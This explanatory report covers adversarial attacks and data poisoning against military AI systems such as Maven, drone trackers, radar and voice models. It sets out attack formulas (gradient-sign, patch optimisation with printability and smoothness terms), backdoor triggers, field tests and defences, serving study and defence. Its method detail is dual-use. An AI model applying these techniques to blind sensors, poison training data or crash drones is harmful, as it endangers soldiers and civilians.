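# Defending military AI against adversarial attacks and data poisoning

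## What are adversarial attacks and data poisoning, and which military systems are exposed to them?

Adversarial attacks and data poisoning are two ways of deliberately making an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail. In an adversarial attack, an attacker alters the input to a trained system. For example, a crew might paint a pattern on a truck so that the software on a drone overhead no longer detects it. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which the system learns, so the fault is present before the system reaches the field. The early cases involved civilian software. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference classification of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks on spam filters from 2004 and on software that recognised computer worms from 2006 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Armed forces now use the same kind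 of software for parts of their surveillance and targeting, and their enemies have a stronger incentive to attack it than spammers do.

### How a model learns, and where an enemy can reach it

Both attacks target a model, which is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "tank". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions, according to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

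A model learns what a tank looks like from labelled examples, not from a description written by a programmer. During training, a program feeds the model these examples, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the parameters capture whatever separates the pictures labelled "tank" from the rest. If most of those tanks stood on sand, sand becomes part of the evidence for a tank. Lohn stresses that the procedure does not distinguish the patterns the designers wanted from those that happened to be in the data.

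The next stage is deployment, when the model receives new inputs and produces answers. Its parameters are usually frozen, though some systems keep training on data from the field.

An enemy can influence both the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in the field, because a drone's camera records what is on the ground and the enemy decides much of what is there. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warned that camouflage, concealment and deception can contaminate both kinds of data even where cyber defences hold. For example, if this year's footage trains next year's model, an army can affect the training data by parking its launchers under one distinctive kind of netting whenever it expects a drone. According to Lohn, an attacker can also go through suppliers, by breaking into the companies that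 design the models or altering the public data that developers start from.

### The attacks and what the attacker knows

Lohn built an adversarial attack to show how easy it is to do. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of Georgetown's Healy Hall a castle, with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of changes too slight for a person to notice, the same classifier labelled it a triceratops, with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Specialists also call this an evasion attack. The changes can also be obvious, and painting a truck works just as well if no person checks the image.

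Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or change its answers for only a handful of chosen inputs. In a 2025 article for The Forge, an Australian defence department website, Shaza Arif gives the example of a sonar classifier that can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones because someone tampered with its training data. Routine testing will usually reveal a general decline in performance, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, but selective poisoning is much harder to notice.

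Backdoors are even harder to detect. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a chosen pattern, word or object. For example, a detector might find every armoured vehicle in testing except those with an orange square on the roof. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. Backdoor attacks are more demanding for the attacker, who must influence both the training data and the later input. However, an army that wants to hide its own vehicles can meet the second requirement by painting the trigger on them.

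How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Lohn gives the example of a crashed spy drone: whoever recovers it can design camouflage against the software that the next drone carries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge, though some attackers can send the model inputs and see its outputs. Across a front line, the enemy often can't see even the outputs, so it must build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

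People disagree about how far limiting access to a model protects a military. The National Academies found that attacks needing unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against air force systems with normal protections. But an attack built on a more accessible model may transfer to the protected one, according to the same chapter. The finding is persuasive for a model on a guarded server at home, but less so for one aboard an aircraft that could crash in enemy territory and be recovered.

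The NIST classification sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage of attack, and the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, it lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it has a separate branch for poisoned data and components, hostile prompts from the user, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model that reads it. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and the extraction of training data both count as privacy attacks. They steal information rather than make a system err, but a black-box attacker who copies a model can then use white-box methods to cause errors.

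### The military systems at stake

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors on drone and satellite imagery | Video frames and satellite photographs | A box around each vehicle, ship or aircraft, with a name and a confidence score | Intelligence analysts, then targeting staff |
| Target recognition in radar images | Pictures built from radar echoes, which work at night and through cloud | The probable type of each vehicle or ship | Analysts, or the guidance computer of a weapon |
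| Signals analysis | Radio, radar and sonar signals | The probable type of transmitter or vessel | Electronic-warfare operators and sonar crews |
| Autonomous vehicles | Camera, laser and radar data | Steering, braking, detection of targets | The vehicle's own controls, sometimes with a person able to override |
| Language models for staffs and commanders | Reports, messages and questions in ordinary language | Summaries, answers, draft plans | Staff officers and commanders |

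The first of these is the best documented, through Maven, a program the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in congressional testimony that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such video for tiny anomalies. Satellite images added to the backlog. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the technology chief of the imaging company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

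OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers at a command post confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The current version is much larger and takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar, infrared and intercepted signals from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Detectors trained on millions of labelled images put yellow boxes on potential targets and blue outlines on friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. An attacker could erase a yellow box to protect a launcher, or erase a blue outline, which could get the people inside it killed.

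In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reported that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, and that the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. People still validate what the software flags, but the pace limits how closely they can look. An official in charge of US geospatial intelligence said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. Nobody has reported those two figures for the same operation, but if 20 people did have to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

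Imagery models also do slower work. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US policy group SCSP, names two proven functions: spotting changes from a known baseline over wide areas, and following particular vehicles, vessels or launchers over time. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys such work from companies. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of a satellite pass. ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection* reports a later contract that adds images from synthetic aperture radar, the technique used to make the radar pictures in the table. Private firms and their subcontractors therefore handle part of the processing between sensor and analyst.

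An autonomous vehicle may use several models together, with one interpreting video, another interpreting radar or laser data, and a third combining the results into a decision. This redundancy can protect the vehicle when an attack fools one sensor. The trend is toward less human involvement. DefenseScoop reports that Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack drone demonstrated autonomous target detection through Maven in a recent exercise. Unlike these other models, language models take prose as input, and an enemy may have written some of it.

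### Why this is not ordinary hacking

A weakness that a model learns in training is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw, which developers can patch by correcting particular lines of code. The same parameters produce the model's right and wrong answers, so a change that corrects its answer for one picture also shifts its answers for others. Developers can retrain the model on the attacker's altered pictures with the correct labels, but this fixes its answers only for those pictures and some similar ones, and the attacker can look for new ones. Lohn judges that retraining takes more resources than finding a new attack, and compares these weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to fix once the product has shipped.

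Machine-learning models are also harder to inspect than ordinary software. A security team can often find a vulnerability in open-source code by reading it, but can learn almost nothing from reading a model's several billion parameters, so a backdoor can go unnoticed. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under certain conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Defences are therefore trusted mostly because they have worked so far. Some attacks also bypass intrusion alarms, since a truck painted to fool a model never touches a computer network.

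The National Academies caution that ordinary threats such as stolen credentials, insiders and vulnerable software frequently outweigh adversarial attacks and data poisoning. A break-in can also enable these newer attacks by giving the attacker the training data or the model itself.

### What changes in war

Companies face these attacks as well, mostly from people who want money and use the easiest methods. Vassilev and colleagues summarise an investigation of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. It found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. A state can do much more, because it has laboratories and captured equipment and can change its method as soon as the old one stops working. Attacks used in peacetime fraud are therefore a poor guide to those a military system will face.

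Military training data can also be scarce. A retailer collects new examples every day, but a military may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, all taken in one season. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold even if nobody attacks it. Engineers call this difference between training data and the data met in use "distribution shift", and in the field it can be hard to tell from an attack. Scarcity pushes developers toward public datasets, which are the easiest to poison. Secrecy also limits training, since the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, according to James Mazol, a senior research official there who spoke at the conference that Harper covered. Outside researchers mostly test attacks and defences on public benchmarks, which the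 National Academies consider inadequate for simulating operational attacks.

An attack on military AI can cause harm that no one can reverse, such as a missile strike based on a poisoned image, whereas a bank can refund a fraudulent payment. Arif also lists fire on friendly forces and escalation that neither side intended, caused by someone acting on corrupted data. These are scenarios, not known incidents. Arif recommends keeping a person in the loop, but admits that this check gives up some of the speed for which the military bought the system.

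### How researchers measure success and failure

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is misleading when targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 image tiles contain a launcher, a model that labels every tile "empty" is 99 percent accurate but finds none of the launchers.

Two other quantities deal with that. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the model reports. A model that finds 8 of the 10 launchers and raises 4 false alarms has a precision of 8/12, or 67 percent, and a recall of 80 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

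F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is about 73 percent. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, but one may matter more than the other in a given mission. The National Academies suggest that a strike may need high precision at the expense of recall, while surveillance may need high recall.

Testers usually score object detectors by mean average precision. A detection counts as correct only if it has the right label and its box overlaps the true box enough, commonly when the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. For each type of object, the tester ranks the detections from most to least confident and goes down the list, recording precision as recall rises. Average precision for that type is the average of those precision values over all levels of recall. The mean over all types is the final score, which is 100 percent for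 a perfect detector.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. An attack that hides 80 of 100 tanks from a detector has a success rate of 80 percent if the attacker wanted to hide them, and zero if the attacker wanted them labelled as buses. A drop in mean average precision is a different measure because it reflects every kind of error across the test set, including errors that do not help the attacker.

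## How does an altered scene fool a sensor model, and does it work outside the laboratory?

A model that analyzes camera images combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so changes too slight to notice in any one pixel can together alter its output. Anyone who has a copy of the model can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Getting the same effect with paint or printed paper on a real vehicle is much harder, because the distance, angle and light keep changing. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect carries over outside the laboratory, and the public evidence from the war in Ukraine consists mostly of photographs and expert opinion.

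### How small changes add up

An adversarial attack reverses the training procedure: it holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the error. Engineers call the measure of error the loss, L. For every pixel, calculus gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, and the list of all these rates is the gradient, ∇L. The simplest attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, uses only the sign of each rate:

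x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, x' is the altered one, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever would raise the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives it as an example of a white-box attack, since the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient.

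A very simple model shows why it works. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and reports "tank" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a tank scores 0.5. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the attacker allows a change of two steps, so ε = 2/255, or about 0.0078. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.0078 × 0.01, or 0.000078, which is negligible. But 10,000 such changes lower it by 0.78, from 0.5 to −0.28, and the model no longer reports a tank. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.)

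Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because about half the changes would raise it and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel out. The typical net shift is 0.000078 × √10,000, or 0.0078, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes. A model can therefore work well on images from a grainy camera and still fail against an attack that looks no worse than grain.

Real networks are not simple sums, and the gradient is a reliable guide only close to the original picture. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

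x(k+1) = clip( x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k))) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" means bringing any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to within ε. Developers use the same procedure to make altered pictures for training more resistant models.

An attacker without the model's parameters can send it many altered pictures and use its outputs to work out where it switches from one label to another, as in the Hop-Skip-Jump attack that Smith and Ingram describe. The attacker can also develop altered pictures that fool a stand-in model, then use them against the target. This often works because models trained on the same task with similar data tend to learn similar patterns.

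### From pixels to paint

An enemy on the ground can put an object in view of a drone's camera, though it usually can't edit the camera's pixels. Brown and colleagues introduced one such object, the adversarial patch, in 2017. A patch covers only a small part of the picture, but the attacker can choose any pattern for it, however conspicuous.

Early printed attacks were fragile. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, recount that altered pictures lost some of their effect when researchers printed and rephotographed them, and lost more when the angle or distance changed. Athalye and colleagues found a way round this, called expectation over transformation. The attacker doesn't optimise the pattern for one picture. A program simulates many random views, with different rotations, sizes and lighting, and looks for the pattern P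 that works best on average:

minimise over P: E[ S( t(x, P) ) ]

Here x is the scene, t is a randomly drawn view of the scene with the pattern in it, S is the detector's confidence that an object is there, and E is the average over all views. Athalye's group used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle.

Du and colleagues applied it to cars seen from the air. They wanted a pattern that would also survive a printer, so they minimised a sum of three terms:

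L(P) = max S + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

The first term is the highest confidence the detector gives to any object in the picture. NPS, the non-printability score, grows as the colours move away from those a printer can produce. TV, total variation, grows with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. The weights δ and γ set how much printability and smoothness count. The team simulated rotations of up to 20 degrees and changes in brightness and contrast, as well as snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves.

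Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the smoothness weight, γ. With no smoothing, digital strips around a car cut the detector's confidence by 33 percent on average. At γ = 1 they cut it by 81 percent. At γ = 40 the pattern was almost a single colour, and the reduction fell to 47 percent.

### RAND's tests of 2022

The main sceptical evidence comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They imagined a US force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and asked whether the enemy could keep it hidden.

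The first test measured how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. The team trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. The network labelled 73 percent of clean pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying Red's knowledge of the model across five levels.

| What Red knows | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
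|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Model design only | 58 | 15% |
| Nothing | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing among ten labels would be right 10 percent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing brought the model's accuracy most of the way down to chance. When the team blurred this attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, Blue's accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its parameters and training data, but in these results secrecy preserved at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. They warn that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that Red's stand-in may have been unusually similar to Blue's model. Red could also alter every pixel, which is impossible when painting a real object.

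They tried two defences on the same network. The first was to keep spare models. Blue splits its training data into three parts, trains a model on each, and deploys one. If an enemy steals that model, Blue swaps in a spare, so the enemy no longer has perfect knowledge of the model in use. But each model learns from only a third of the data, and under the black-box attack these models were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all of it. Blue is therefore better off without the spares unless theft is likely.

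The second was to shuffle each picture's pixels before the model saw them, in a way that Red would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 percent. This kind of network finds objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling breaks up.

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler with patches attached to it around a remote high-desert property, and laid other patches along its route. A professional drone photographer filmed from up to 400 feet. The team had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors. In an earlier digital test, the patches cut detection almost to zero for all three.

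The printed patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet (30 metres), the detectors still detected something, but drew their boxes wrongly and split the Jeep into two objects. Higher up, this effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a patch meant for a distant surveillance aircraft might have to be as big as a football field, which would make it useless for anything that moves.

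The field result reflects both the weakness of printed patches and a large distribution shift, so it isn't a clean comparison with the rehearsal. In the rehearsal, the team pasted patches into images from the datasets the detectors had been trained on. In the field, the team tested the detectors in a new place, on a vehicle that none of them had a label for. Two of the detectors had not been built for desert scenes, and one of those two often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

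The team based a defence on the height limit. Blue can enlarge or shrink each picture and run separate models at several scales, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. This requires building and running several models. Blue could use fewer resources by running one model that recognises targets when they are very small, which would force Red to make its patch enormous.

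Paint does little against radar, so an attacker has to change the echo. The team studied corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes with three faces at right angles that bounce a radar pulse back where it came from. A reflector one foot wide appears on radar as a surface of 500 square metres. Working entirely in simulation, the team computed the echo of such a reflector and added it to public radar images of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent when the reflectors were centred on the vehicles, but stayed at 57 percent when they were scattered at random around the scene.

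Retraining on images that included the reflectors restored it to 56 percent. Blue has to notice the reflectors before it can retrain, but they appear as conspicuous bright spots in a radar image, which gives Blue a reason to check the scene with a camera. The team expected that larger reflectors could hide a scene completely, but did not test them. Red could also transmit false echoes, which requires tracking the radar very accurately. False echoes would fool a human analyst as well as a model, so the team saw no reason for Red to use an attack that fools only the model. They concluded that AI adds no practical weakness to radar surveillance. All the published attacks on radar models that they found in 2022 were digital.

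For signals intelligence, the team tested software that identifies speakers and transcribes speech. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds static too faint to hear. It made a transcription model write down a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". They then compared the attack with cruder methods on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The speaker-identification model was right 82 percent of the time on clean clips and 70 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its accuracy fell to 75 percent when they lowered the volume, 56 percent when they added ordinary static, and 32 percent when they cut the sampling rate (how many times a second a recording measures the sound). A cut of just 10 percent reduced accuracy significantly without any difference a listener would notice.

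The comparison favours the crude methods partly because of how the team set it up. They built the Carlini-Wagner static to fool a transcription model but tested it on a model with a different job. Against the kind of model it was made for, it can succeed every time. Its main weaknesses are that it needs full knowledge of the model and did not work after passing through a loudspeaker and a radio. In the team's own radio test, even unaltered clips arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe. The team noted a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only the model's outputs and worked over the air in 70 to 100 percent of trials, though in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker. They thought voice was the one area where AI might add risk.

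Blue can defend itself by training on recordings at many sampling rates, or by reducing every recording to the lowest common rate, which loses detail. It can also check recordings for tampering. Statistical tests could distinguish clips altered by the crude methods from clean ones, but Carlini-Wagner clips were much harder to detect.

**Combining sensors.** A patch that fools a camera has no effect on radar or on a radio intercept, so the team mainly recommended combining all three. They warned against doing this by majority vote, citing a fatal accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds its software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it erased its record of her movement. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so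 a majority vote would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping one running list of objects and matching every new detection to it, whatever the label. This is difficult to engineer, and it helps only where several sensors have looked at the same place at about the same time.

### Is the risk overstated?

Zhang and colleagues estimated that even if a patch on a moving vehicle worked 99 percent of the time, Blue would still spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. At 30 frames a second, a failure in 1 percent of frames means one sighting per 100 frames. In a footnote, they add the condition that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

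That condition is doubtful, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same angle, distance and light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose conditions change only every ten seconds, and the patch works in 99 percent of those ten-second stretches. The vehicle would then appear about once every 17 minutes on average and stay visible for ten seconds, which may be long enough to aim at it. The true interval depends on how fast conditions change, which the study did not measure.

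Some later evidence suggests that errors can persist. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a chosen person and adjust their distance to keep that person the same size in the picture. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking software lock on to a small part of the umbrella. The box around the software's target shrinks, as it would if the person were moving away, so the drone flies closer. The error has to last for many frames, or the drone would recover.

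The team tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in 60 percent of flights, close enough for a net gun. It came within 6 metres in 30 percent and never crashed. Two lighter models that follow from about 2 metres crashed in 60 and 80 percent of flights.

A tracker compares each frame with a reference picture of its target and steers the drone that takes the next frame. An attack's effect therefore persists partly because of how the tracker works, whereas the detectors in the Jeep test examined each frame independently. The umbrella result shows that the 3.3-second figure can't be assumed to apply to trackers, but it leaves the question open for detectors. Transfer was also limited, since only one of the team's umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern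 happened to resemble a standing person. Most such drones track from within 20 metres, far closer than a surveillance aircraft.

The 100-foot limit is even less convincing, because Du and colleagues had already exceeded it. They printed a pattern on a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, put it on car roofs and filmed from a drone at 60 metres, or about 200 feet. For two of the cars, confidence scores fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. They also laid printed strips on the ground around a car and filmed it from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up. The car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288.

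The patch worked less well on some cars. Woo and Lee reprint the average results of this field trial. On the street, cars with a roof patch kept between 20 and 34 percent of their original score. In the car park they kept 21, 51 and 75 percent, depending on the car and the light. A car that starts at 0.9 has to lose about 45 percent of its score to drop below 0.5, the usual cut-off for reporting an object. On these averages, the car that kept 75 percent would still have been reported.

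Du's team had advantages an army would seldom have. They filmed from a fixed height at a place they had already photographed, and optimised the pattern for that scene and that detector. But their result suggests that the limit is better stated in pixels than in feet. A patch must cover enough pixels for the camera to resolve its pattern, while a detector can find a vehicle with fewer. Between those two thresholds, the vehicle is visible but the patch doesn't work, as happened with the Jeep. With a better camera or a longer lens, this happens at greater heights. Neither team tested cameras on high-flying aircraft or satellites.

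Woo and Lee's digital tests on the same street scene give reason for caution about laboratory results. Strips around the car cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a roof patch, but the roof patch did better in the field trial. Strips on the ground are easy to misalign, while a roof patch moves with the car. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had reported that patterns placed beside the target worked well and transferred well between detectors.

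The second warning is that a patch doesn't need a clever design to work. The detector had a mean average precision of 56 percent on clean pictures. An optimised roof patch cut it to 6 percent, and a patch with a random pattern cut it to 20 percent, so most of the damage came from having any patch on the roof. This supports RAND's point that simple methods can rival sophisticated ones, but it also means the detector is vulnerable to both.

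### Heat, several sensors and decoys

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so printed colours don't help against them. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, instead used cold patches worn in clothing. The patches stay at about 24°C for up to ten hours and appear as dark, smooth-edged shapes in the infrared image. The team used only the detector's confidence scores to search for one layout that would work on many people, and simulated wrinkled clothing and body movement during the search. Outdoors, the patches hid the wearer in 93 percent of trials, including 100 percent from 4.8 to 6 metres and 85 percent at 8.4 metres, the longest distance tested. The rate fell because a more distant person fills fewer pixels, which also made the Jeep's patches fail.

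The success rate also depended heavily on the detector. In digital tests on one dataset, a layout made for the model under attack succeeded 90 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN, the type of detector RAND had used, and 20 percent of the time against DETR, a newer transformer-based design. A layout made for a third model, YOLOv3, succeeded 60 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN and 14 percent against DETR. An army would therefore gain some protection by keeping its choice of model secret, more than the small RAND image test suggested.

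A cold patch's pattern is fixed once it is made, and its edges blur as heat spreads through the material. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch whose emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily a surface radiates heat, can be changed electrically. A surface's heat radiation is eσT⁴, where e is its emissivity, σ is a physical constant and T is its temperature. Changing e alters how hot the surface looks without heating or cooling it, so the pattern could adapt to its surroundings. There is little evidence yet of how this design would perform in a war.

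Blue can't assume that a single object will fool only one type of sensor. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, published by Cao and colleagues in 2021, describes a physical attack on self-driving systems that combine a camera with lidar. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor. Hu and colleagues cite a more recent attack, CDUPatch, against detectors that combine visible light and infrared. Combining sensors still makes an attack harder, particularly when one of them is a radio intercept.

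The larger gap in the RAND study is its omission of decoys, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. A hidden launcher has to go undetected in nearly every frame, but a decoy only has to fool the detector occasionally. If a detector mistook a painted shape for a launcher in just 1 percent of frames, it would, on the study's assumption, raise a false alarm every 3.3 seconds. The team acknowledged that enough false alarms could overwhelm Blue's analysts or force them to ignore the system. They also pointed out that every decoy gives Blue a new training example.

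The RAND researchers also left out attacks through computer networks, reasoning that an intruder could do worse things there than alter pixels. Smith and Ingram cite the RAND study and agree that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but they argue that an attacker who already has access to the network will often find it more practical to tamper with the AI than to calculate an adversarial patch. Such an attacker might slow the model down or flood its users with false positives.

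RAND's conclusion therefore holds up best for the case it studied most closely, in which several kinds of sensor observe a moving vehicle from far away. It is least convincing at the short ranges where small drones operate, and it does not extend to decoys. RAND advised the Pentagon to keep reproducing new attacks and testing them under realistic conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since taken up that work in its SABER program.

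### Tyres and zebra stripes

Armies are already altering scenes to fool sensors while this debate continues. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Ukraine had recently begun using missiles that find their target by comparing an infrared image with stored pictures. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that a senior US official confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse such missiles.

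The official was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who made a more general claim. Moore called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. Moore gave no test results and did not say that any missile had missed because of tyres. Russia has not explained the tyres. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* notes that Fighterbomber, the source of one widely shared photograph, gave no reason for them. Some observers thought they might protect against drone explosions.

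It is also unclear whether the missiles that the tyres were meant to fool use a trained model. An image-matching missile may simply compare its sensor's view with a stored picture, and tyres could spoil that comparison without any machine learning being involved. The same doubt applies to the warships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* infers that Russia repainted them to break up their outlines for the same kind of missile. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the concrete at Engels-2 and of a submarine at a naval base, the latter with a fake sail (the tower on a submarine's hull). These look like decoys, which RAND did not study.

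A case from June 2026 is more closely connected to trained models. Pictures appeared of Russian army trucks painted in black and white stripes while Ukraine was sending drones to hunt supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes two specialists who think the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said a detector would perform worse on patterns missing from its training data. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the model learned from.

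On this account, the stripes are a distribution shift that an army creates on purpose. It can paint them without a gradient, a stand-in model or any knowledge of the enemy's software. The defender may have wanted a narrow model. De Cubber pointed out that a model trained to find military buses should not generalise to school buses, and a model that strict will also be easier to confuse with paint.

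There are good reasons to doubt that the stripes protect much. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* relays three objections from analysts: many drones also carry thermal cameras, which paint may hardly affect; developers can retrain their models quickly; and a striped truck is easier for a person to see. Human operators still fly the battlefield drones remotely, according to the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), which comes from Humphreys's own group. The US-made Hornet drone reportedly lets an operator pick a target that AI may have flagged and then completes the attack itself, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike.

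How long a disguise lasts depends on how fast the other side retrains its model. Humphreys estimated that a model would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to recognise them. Russia could then change the pattern, and a truck with black and white swirls has already appeared. Moore had made a similar point in 2024, saying that if it takes six months to teach a model about tyres on wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. Moore wanted troops in the field to be able to label new pictures themselves and have a model retrained on them. Zhang and colleagues thought that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and sending out a software update only hours. They thought noticing the deception would be the slow and unpredictable part, and said it could depend on luck. A detector that misses a striped truck raises no alarm, so Ukraine would have to find the truck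 some other way to learn that the paint had worked.

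## Why is it so hard to build a model that resists adversarial attacks?

Retraining a detector on striped trucks helps only after someone has found and photographed a few of them. Developers would prefer a model that resists alterations that were not in its training data, and researchers have been trying to build one for more than a decade. Some train the model on attacks, which partly works but takes a great deal of computing and lowers accuracy somewhat. Others clean or screen the inputs, but many of those defences failed once attackers took them into account. Mathematical guarantees also exist and are sound, but they usually cover changes far smaller than a printed patch.

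### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. The developer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ: E[ max over δ: L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the attacker's change. In the inner part, the attacker finds the change that raises the loss L the most. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep the average loss low despite these changes. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so the training program runs a many-step attack on each picture and adjusts the parameters to label the attacked version correctly. Then it attacks again from scratch, because the old changes no longer hit the weak points of the updated model. A single round of retraining on altered pictures leaves out this repetition.

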